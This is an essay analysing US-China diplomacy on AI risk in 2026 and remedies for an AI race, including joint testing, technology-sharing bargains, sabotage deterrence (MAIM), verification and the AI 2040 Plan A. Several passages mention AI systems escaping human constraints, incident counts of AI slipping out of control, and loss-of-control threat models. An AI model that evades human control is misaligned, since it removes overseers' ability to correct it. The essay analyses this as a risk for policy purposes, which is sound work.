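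The speech therefore contains elements of all three explanations. "Misunderstanding" could refer to a mistake about AI itself, but it better fits the danger that one government might misread the other's intentions or mistake an accident for an attack. The incident channel addresses accidents. According to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026), each country would use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own AI models.

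Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closest to the pooling that the honest-mistake view recommends. But they could share testing methods without sharing any results, in which case each would get better at measuring the danger of its own systems but learn nothing about the other's.

In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Accounts differ on what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation." *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist" instead of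 "robust," and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes him as opposing global regulation.

If Trump meant in the speech that he opposes all strict AI regulation, he probably thinks the danger is small or the drawbacks of rules are very large. If he meant only global regulation, he might accept strict American rules but refuse to let other countries help write them. His remarks elsewhere, including his reluctance in September to add guardrails, fit the first reading better.

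Trump and Xi met for an hour the same day. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first applying the commitment to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

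The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for human control, and that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence." BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails," a phrase that appears in neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's.

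Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to other military action. It would not prevent a company from losing control of an AI system during training or testing, when no military decision is involved.

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange on testing or a working incident channel. The commitment on military decisions is the most specific result reported from Shenzhen, and only one government has described it.

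### How dangerous each government thinks AI is

No senior official in either country appears to have published a probability of losing control of AI, so outsiders can only infer their estimates from general remarks. Trump's remarks suggest that his estimate is low. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that before Shenzhen he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he believes this, he resembles State A before it learned the true risk. But he also wants the United States to win, and that may be part of why he believes it.

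Chinese leaders talk about danger more often. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on both countries to guard against risks and discuss rules that would apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong.

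*Qiushi* is written for party officials, so the essay is better evidence of elite opinion than a speech to foreign visitors. It shows that the party allows its members to discuss human extinction as a serious possibility, but not that Xi shares the fear or that China would give up a project because of it. The essay also supports China's diplomatic position, since global rules are easier to justify the more frightening AI seems. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

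Prominent scientists in the two countries agree more about AI risk than their leaders do. In July 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, met in Shanghai and signed a joint warning about loss of control. The signatories were already worried, so the statement isn't evidence of what most researchers in either country think. But it shows that scientists with access to Chinese officials have argued that the danger is real.

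China's leaders talk about the danger of AI and Trump dismisses it, yet the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Stanford University's *AI Index* published in 2025, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos did not ask about catastrophe, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Even so, the results make it unlikely that either government is just repeating what its public believes.

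Huxiu reports that CLTR, a British research center, had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI systems slipping out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Trump opposed new limits in September and again in November. A government that ignores such evidence might be willing to accept a high risk. It might also honestly think the risk is low, since most such incidents are far smaller than a catastrophe and an official who initially put the risk at 1% could read about hundreds of them without coming to think it was high.

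### Whether they look for evidence of danger

A mistaken State A has more to gain from evidence of danger than State B does, so the American and Chinese governments' attitudes to international scientific assessments are another clue to which state each resembles.

The main assessment of AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second in February 2026, as *Time* reported, while China backed the second. That month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers.

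The United States appeared to behave like State B and China like State A, but the American government has other reasons to vote against a UN body, and it is still looking for evidence. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and the administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A government that wanted to avoid bad news about AI would have little reason to do either, though State B might do both to make its systems safer.

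China's support for the assessments is weak evidence too. Backing a report doesn't commit a government to anything, and supporting the UN wins China favor with countries that want a say in how AI develops. Giving international experts access to unreleased systems would be stronger evidence from either government.

### What each government hopes to gain

The American *AI Action Plan*, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, treats global dominance in AI as a national goal. In September, Trump gave preserving American leadership as his reason for not adding guardrails. In the decision rule, he was saying either that B is large or that O is very low because holding back lets China win.

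China's public plans focus more on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and software agents by 2027. In Shenzhen, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged Asia-Pacific countries to use AI to upgrade their industries. This fits Mateusz's view that the party has mainly wanted practical uses of AI. If so, China expects benefits that both countries could enjoy, and winning the race matters less to it than the US government supposes. However, published plans would not describe a secret military project, and the chips and models that serve practical uses also serve military ones.

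These statements can be checked against actions. The American government lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under license but nothing more advanced. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended its controls to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, and the new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Reuters' sources say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centers.

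A government that feared only loss of control would have reason to slow its own companies as well as China's. The United States has slowed only China's, which suggests that it values its lead. But a fear of catastrophe could also explain chip controls. A state that expects its rival to be reckless would want to deny it chips, and Aschenbrenner wants a large lead so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. How the government uses its lead is therefore better evidence of its motives than its efforts to get one. So far Trump has opposed using the lead to slow down, even though companies such as Anthropic have paused some of their work.

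China complains that the controls hold back its companies and has responded by building its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that this was why China had ordered few H200s. A government that mainly feared AI might have accepted the chip shortage as a convenient way to slow development. China's effort to escape the controls shows that it wants to keep advancing, perhaps because it values the technology or because it does not want to depend on a rival.

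Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a company catch up at much lower cost. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. China answered the accusation but still took part in the September talks, which Huxiu sees as a sign that both governments want to keep accident prevention separate from the AI race. Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda.

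Separating the two made it easier for the governments to agree on something, but they gave up the chance to learn how each would respond if the other offered to change its behavior in the race. The talks therefore produced almost no evidence about whether distrust or ambition is driving the race.

### How much risk each would accept

Risk tolerance is the hardest element to observe, because a decision to go ahead reveals it only in combination with an estimate of the danger. If a state with no rival goes ahead at an estimated risk p, and holding back is worth 0, the decision rule implies that

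D / B < (1 − p) / p.

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and goes ahead must consider catastrophe less than 49 times as bad as success is good. At 20%, it must consider catastrophe less than 4 times as bad. So if Trump's low estimate is sincere, he could be quite cautious and still make the decisions he has made. Chinese leaders would seem much more willing to take risks if they believe *Qiushi*'s warning and continue anyway.

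But the inference fails because China has a rival. Like State A facing State B, a Chinese government that deeply feared AI might still go ahead if it was sure the United States would not stop. Nobody can estimate China's risk tolerance without knowing what it expects the United States to do.

### What each thinks of the other

American officials describe China as a danger in its own right. Bessent said in November that keeping a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks. The same day, he said China was probably many years behind in chips.

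That second claim weakens the argument that distrust forces the United States to hurry. If China could not build a comparable system for years, the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead. But China's models may be much closer to American ones than its chips are. Huxiu cites figures from Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 scored 1,464, so users would prefer Claude's answer only about 55% of the time. The website tests released models on everyday questions, so the gap between unreleased models may be larger. An American official could honestly believe either that China is years behind or that it is close, and the two beliefs call for different policies.

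Chinese officials say less about what they expect from the United States. They regularly ask for "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and present American chip controls as an attempt to constrain China. A government that sees the controls this way would have reason to doubt American offers of joint restraint, since a pause would preserve the American lead. The United States has a similar reason to doubt Chinese calls for global rules, which could slow the leader more than the follower.

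In Shenzhen, Trump offered a different basis for trust, telling Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Even if both men believe this, such trust ends when one of them leaves office. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, put more weight on military talks and crisis procedures at lower levels. He told the Associated Press that these suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

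### Tactics and divided governments

Both governments talk about AI risk in ways that suit their positions. The United States is ahead, and Trump says the danger is small, while China is behind in chips and its officials call for common rules. Each government might make the same statements whatever it privately believed, so they are close to what Crawford and Sobel call cheap talk.

Statements that go against a government's interest deserve more weight. In November, Bessent told China that AI poses a shared risk, though the White House has little to gain from saying so because it strengthens the case for limits that Trump opposes. His statement suggests that at least part of the administration takes some of the dangers seriously. He did not say which ones, and he may have been thinking of cyberattacks or military accidents rather than loss of control.

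One official's words also cannot be taken as the view of a whole government. Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. He later played down the disagreement, saying that all officials were committed to following the president's instructions, AsiaOne reports. If Bessent sees AI as a shared danger and Trump does not, the United States could negotiate like State A and decide like State B. China's foreign ministry calls for global rules, but it could not or would not say when the dialogue would meet. The Commerce Ministry reported the first exchange, and the officials who decide what Chinese companies may build could hold different views.

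The public record is consistent with the US government believing that the danger is low and expecting a large prize. If the true risk is high, this would be an honest mistake if Trump would change course on learning it, and a difference of interests if he would not. China has repeatedly warned about the danger while continuing development, which is consistent with distrust. China could also be like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, which would race even if the leader paused, or it could be warning of danger to slow its rival.

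Neither government has publicly responded in a way that could distinguish between these possibilities. Neither has announced that it canceled a frontier system because of strong evidence of danger, and neither has offered the other verified proof that it had stopped building one.

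## Which remedies fit which cause

Governments may have to respond to another state's AI project before they know why that state is pursuing it. Their choice of remedy matters, as the invented states show. Learning the true risk changes State A's expected gain from 8 to −10, so it stops without payment. State B expects to gain 10 even at that risk, so only a payment or an expected penalty above 10 will stop it.

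The table shows how high a payment would have to be to stop each state. In the first two columns, no rival is building.

| What other states have already done | State A, believing 2% | State B, knowing 20% | State A, knowing 20%, with a rival building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 8 | Above 10 | Above 8 |
| Proved that the risk is 20% | 0 | Above 10 | Above 8 |
| Proved that no rival is building | Above 8 | Above 10 | 0 |

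A remedy that fits the cause can remove the need to pay a state for restraint, while one that doesn't fit leaves the price unchanged. Evidence can also lower the price for a state that is both mistaken and ambitious. If State B believed the risk was 5%, it would expect to gain 25 by going ahead, so other states would have to pay it more than 25 to hold back. Learning the true risk would not stop it, but would reduce that price to a little more than 10.

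### Testing together

Evidence corrects a government's mistake only if that government believes it, and governments have reason to doubt a rival's warnings. Joint testing could help. Two governments would agree on a test, and on which results would count as dangerous, before either knew how its own systems would perform. Each would then run the test with the other's experts present. Agreeing in advance would make a bad result harder to explain away.

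The worrying result in the earlier example was three times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one. One such result would raise State A's estimate from 2% to about 6%, still below its risk threshold of 10%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to more than 15%, and State A would stop. A shared scientific assessment works the same way, but more slowly, by collecting results from many tests and having experts from several countries judge them.

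Rivals have shared safety knowledge before. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic technologies for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. More complex methods are harder to share because scientists have to work closely together to pass on their know-how without revealing secrets. Sharing AI tests poses a similar problem.

### Paying with technology

State B needs a different kind of offer. Suppose a bystander, State C, would lose 90 in a catastrophe. If State B builds with a 20% risk of catastrophe, State C loses 18 on average, so State C would gain by paying State B 11 to stop. But State B could take the money and build anyway.

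Continuing benefits are safer than a single payment. If State B discounts the future by 5% a year, a benefit of 0.6 a year with no end date is worth 12 to it, so in any year it would lose more by breaking the agreement than the 10 it would gain from building. If the benefits had an end date, the remaining ones would eventually be worth less than 10, and State B would then build.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because the leader can stop sharing if the other state breaks its promise. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons.

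Sharing technology could persuade a laggard to pause when assurances cannot. In one of Roussel and colleagues' examples, the laggard races even when it knows that the leader has paused. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −2, their figures imply that the laggard expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from joining the pause. The leader expects 0.51 if the laggard races and 0.88 if both pause. If the leader shared technology worth 0.1 to the laggard in return for a pause, both would do better than if the laggard raced.

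Such bargains are not always possible. When technological leadership is very valuable, *The IAEA Solution* finds that rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a rival close behind would demand too many concessions, while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer any.

The leader also needs something to share that won't help the laggard build what it has promised to forgo. Even nuclear technology is hard to divide this way. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI is even harder to divide, because better chips and training methods improve almost every use of it. But shared technology brings benefits before the race is over, whereas Tan's prize sharing relies on the winner to keep its promise afterwards.

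### Threatening to stop a project

A large enough expected penalty would also stop State B. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in 2025. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against critics, arguing that no promise of good behavior would reassure the rivals of a state about to gain sole control of superintelligence. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to success, and they can do so because frontier AI depends on a few huge data centers.

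The proposal is meant to make such threats more predictable. States would explain which projects they would act against, begin with mild responses and accept inspections, so that no state would attack because of a false alarm. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. The decision rule shows when this is correct. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and let k be what a failed project costs State B. Going ahead is then worth 10(1 − s) − sk, and State B stops if

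s > 10 / (10 + k).

| Cost of a failed project to State B | Chance of sabotage needed to stop it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
| 5 | 67% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 90 | 10% |

If State B loses nothing by failing, it will try unless it is certain to fail. A failed project wastes its investment, but deterring State B may also require a threat to damage more than the AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes this as the difference between denial, which makes a project likely to fail, and punishment, which makes a state regret even a successful one. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects rather than end them, which may not deter a government that expects to gain world dominance. Punishment could be severe enough to deter it, but is more likely than sabotage to start a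 war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. Mild responses could push the rival toward less dangerous methods, and protecting its project would divert resources from research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than halt it permanently. That may be enough if safety researchers use the extra time well.

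The critics' other main objection is that states could not agree on when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government could keep advancing without ever taking an obviously forbidden step. MIRI adds that states would need inspections to monitor the line, but under MAIM they would get those inspections by threatening to attack when someone crossed it.

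Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But that example involves a sudden, visible disaster, and the critics worry about gradual progress inside a data center.

IAPS estimates how likely the whole sequence is, taking the United States as the leader. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they show that the sequence requires several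 uncertain steps.

MAIM may work better against distrust than against ambition. In the race model, State A should hold back at a risk of 20% if its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. A 44% chance of stopping the rival's project would have the same effect, because State A cares only whether the rival ends up with a system. If State A thought its rival was only 20% likely to hold back voluntarily, a 31% chance of successful sabotage would be enough. State A could then hold back without much trust, provided sabotage did not lead to war.

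### Proof and small steps

Inspections could give State A the same confidence with less danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Because the members would not trust each other, the agreement relies on verification. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues judge that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also say that governments lack the political will.

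Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about verification in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other military forces. But AI is part of both the economy and the armed forces, and the same system can serve either, so an inspector who could tell what a system was for might also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

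That could reduce fears about weapons, but it would do little about loss of control, which could begin in a civilian laboratory. Limits on computing power are more relevant to that danger. They may also be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips without reading everything that runs on them.

Governments can also build trust through small reciprocal steps. Suppose State A thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival wants mutual restraint, less than the 44% it needs to choose restraint itself. It proposes that each side open one data center to inspectors. A rival that wants restraint always agrees, while one that plans to race agrees half the time to look cooperative. If the rival agrees, State A's estimate rises to 46%. If it agrees to a second such step, the estimate rises to 63%.

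State A learns nothing from a step that a state planning to race would always accept. Allowing inspections of a data center that does only routine work is therefore much weaker evidence that a state isn't planning to race than allowing inspections of one that trains frontier systems.

### How the ozone treaty combined them

Governments have used all these remedies together before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

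The Montreal Protocol provides for expert panels to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. New evidence soon changed decisions. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted strict limits, but in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them, days after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss. DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes, so evidence may not have been its only reason. Governments agreed in 1990 to end most use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996.

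Evidence was not enough to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. They had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and expected to need far more refrigerators. In 1990 rich countries created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, so it had less to gain from doing so. The restrictions also reassured members that producers could not escape the limits by moving to a country without them. Scientists could partly check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

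Governments have had joint scientific assessments of climate change since 1990, but these have changed policy less than the assessments of ozone depletion did. CFCs were a small industry with good substitutes, and American officials calculated that cutting them would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if no other country acted. Fossil fuels power whole economies, and much of the benefit of using less of them goes to other countries and later generations. A government can therefore accept climate science and still prefer that others make the cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified, set binding targets only for richer countries and did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

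Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate. But countries expect large gains from it, as they do from fossil fuels, so a fund the size of the ozone treaty's would be far too small. Scientists also cannot detect a dangerous training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026, a detailed plan for AI that combines the same kinds of remedies. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

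In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses the training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that companies would reveal how they train AI, while customers' conversations would stay private.

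Publishing research is the plan's main remedy for honest mistakes. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports it because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop using them. But the results would also reach State B and might help it progress faster.

The plan also offers benefits to states with different interests. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, explains that China is losing the race in the scenario, so it would gain from an enforced tie. Other countries would get data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The United States would give up its lead, so it would agree only if it feared a race more than it valued winning one.

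Verification addresses distrust. The plan projects that the two governments would locate 98.5% of existing AI chips through customer records and the size of data centers, then move the chips to sites that both sides can inspect. It estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to 80,000 Hours, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data center.

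Computing power also keeps growing during any pause, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much. To guard against this, each side would be able to disable the computing power the other had added since the deal, either with a kill switch or by destroying new data centers built in a third country. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that a rival could destroy the buildings without killing anyone.

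The authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. With State A's payoffs, Plan A is worth −5 at that risk, compared with 0 for a lasting halt and −18 for a race with a 20% risk. State A should therefore prefer Plan A to a halt that has more than a 28% chance of collapsing into such a race. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race. At a 50% risk, the race would be worth −45, and State A should prefer Plan A to a halt with even a 12% chance of collapsing.

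This is the main difference between Plan A and the kind of halt Scher and colleagues propose. *Introducing Plan A* argues that a long halt would probably fail, because arms control agreements often break down and dangerous AI will eventually need much less computing power. If governments could keep a halt in place as long as safety research required, the case for accepting a 15% risk would be much weaker.

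The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China gives way. Publishing the research revealed the disagreement, but didn't show whether the regulators read the evidence differently or wanted different things. The critique calls it unlikely that governments would let a rival cripple their economies without first agreeing how to resolve such cases. It adds that a country less dependent on AI might destroy both sides' computing power to gain an advantage.

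One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race, and invited critics to propose a better one. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not explain why a cautious government would sign.

The critique also argues that China is unlikely to want the deal, because it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in many other industries. The author answered that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan also gives too little weight to other countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power, and would want something in return.

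### When governments choose the wrong remedy

Suppose State C wrongly thinks State B has honestly misjudged the danger, and briefs it on the risk. State B already knows the risk, but the briefing also shows what the system can do. If it persuades State B that success is worth 40 instead of 30, State B's expected gain rises from 10 to 18, and so does the incentive needed to stop it. If State C also shares safety methods that halve the risk to 10%, the expected gain rises to 29. Sharing those methods would make the world safer if State B was going to build anyway, but it would also make State B harder to stop. The briefing might also reveal how close the two states are in the race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found can lead both to take more risks.

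The opposite mistake is to treat State A as an ambitious rival. A payment of 9 would stop it, but a briefing would have stopped it without any payment. A hostile response could do more harm. If State C starts its own project so as not to fall behind, State A has a rival, and learning the true risk is no longer enough to stop it. State A would also need proof that State C has stopped.

In these examples, both mistakes can end with someone building at a 20% risk, but they differ mainly in what State C can do next. If a briefing fails, State C can still offer payment or threaten a penalty, and it has learned something about State B. Calling off a race is harder, because by then each side has evidence that the other is dangerous.

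Suppose State C thinks the chance that the other state is merely mistaken is m. Paying 11 immediately would stop either kind of state. Briefing first and paying only if the other state carries on costs 11(1 − m) on average, plus L, the harm from the information that State C gives away. Briefing first is therefore cheaper if

L < 11m.

If the two explanations are equally likely, State C should brief first as long as the harm from sharing the information, L, is below 5.5. If the chance of a mistake is only 10%, the limit falls to 1.1. State C can reduce L by sharing evidence of danger without the methods behind it, although a vaguer warning is less convincing.

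This reasoning assumes there is time for a second attempt. If the other state is weeks from finishing a dangerous system, a failed briefing may leave no time to stop it another way, so State C may have to offer payment or threaten a penalty at once. Governments that wait until a crisis to share evidence will therefore find it harder to rely on a briefing alone.

If State C mistakes State B for a distrustful state, it is dangerous for State C to stop first and hope that State B will follow. It is much less dangerous for State C to offer to stop only if State B does too, with inspectors checking both. If State B refused, State C would have given up little and would have learned that distrust was probably not the only obstacle. But a distrustful state might also refuse if it thought the inspectors were spies, so the offer has to protect its secrets.

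### Steps that help whatever the cause

Research on verification is useful whatever the cause. A distrustful state needs proof that its rival has stopped, and so do anyone paying State B to stop and a government deciding whether to carry out a threat. IAPS recommends this research whether or not one favors MAIM, along with AI safety research and efforts to make governments more aware of the risks. However, Stafford and colleagues found that a modest reduction in risk can encourage states to race, so safety research works best alongside limits on the race itself.

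Protecting data centers from attack is harder to recommend as a remedy for every cause. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. But MAIM and Plan A both depend on keeping some computing power vulnerable. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that a state cannot get the full benefits of both protection and vulnerability. Resilience is the better choice if the main danger is a panicked attack, but vulnerability is better if the main danger is a secret bid for dominance.

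Mueller recommends being able to tell who carried out a covert attack, since a government that blames the wrong country could start a war by mistake. He also favors talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks, and the incident channel they agreed on in September could serve this purpose if it starts working.

He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring. Fearon argues in the same collection that AI is unlikely to let any country destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a first strike, which would make winning the AI race less valuable and losing it less frightening. Mueller doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because AI companies get more attention and raise money by promising more.
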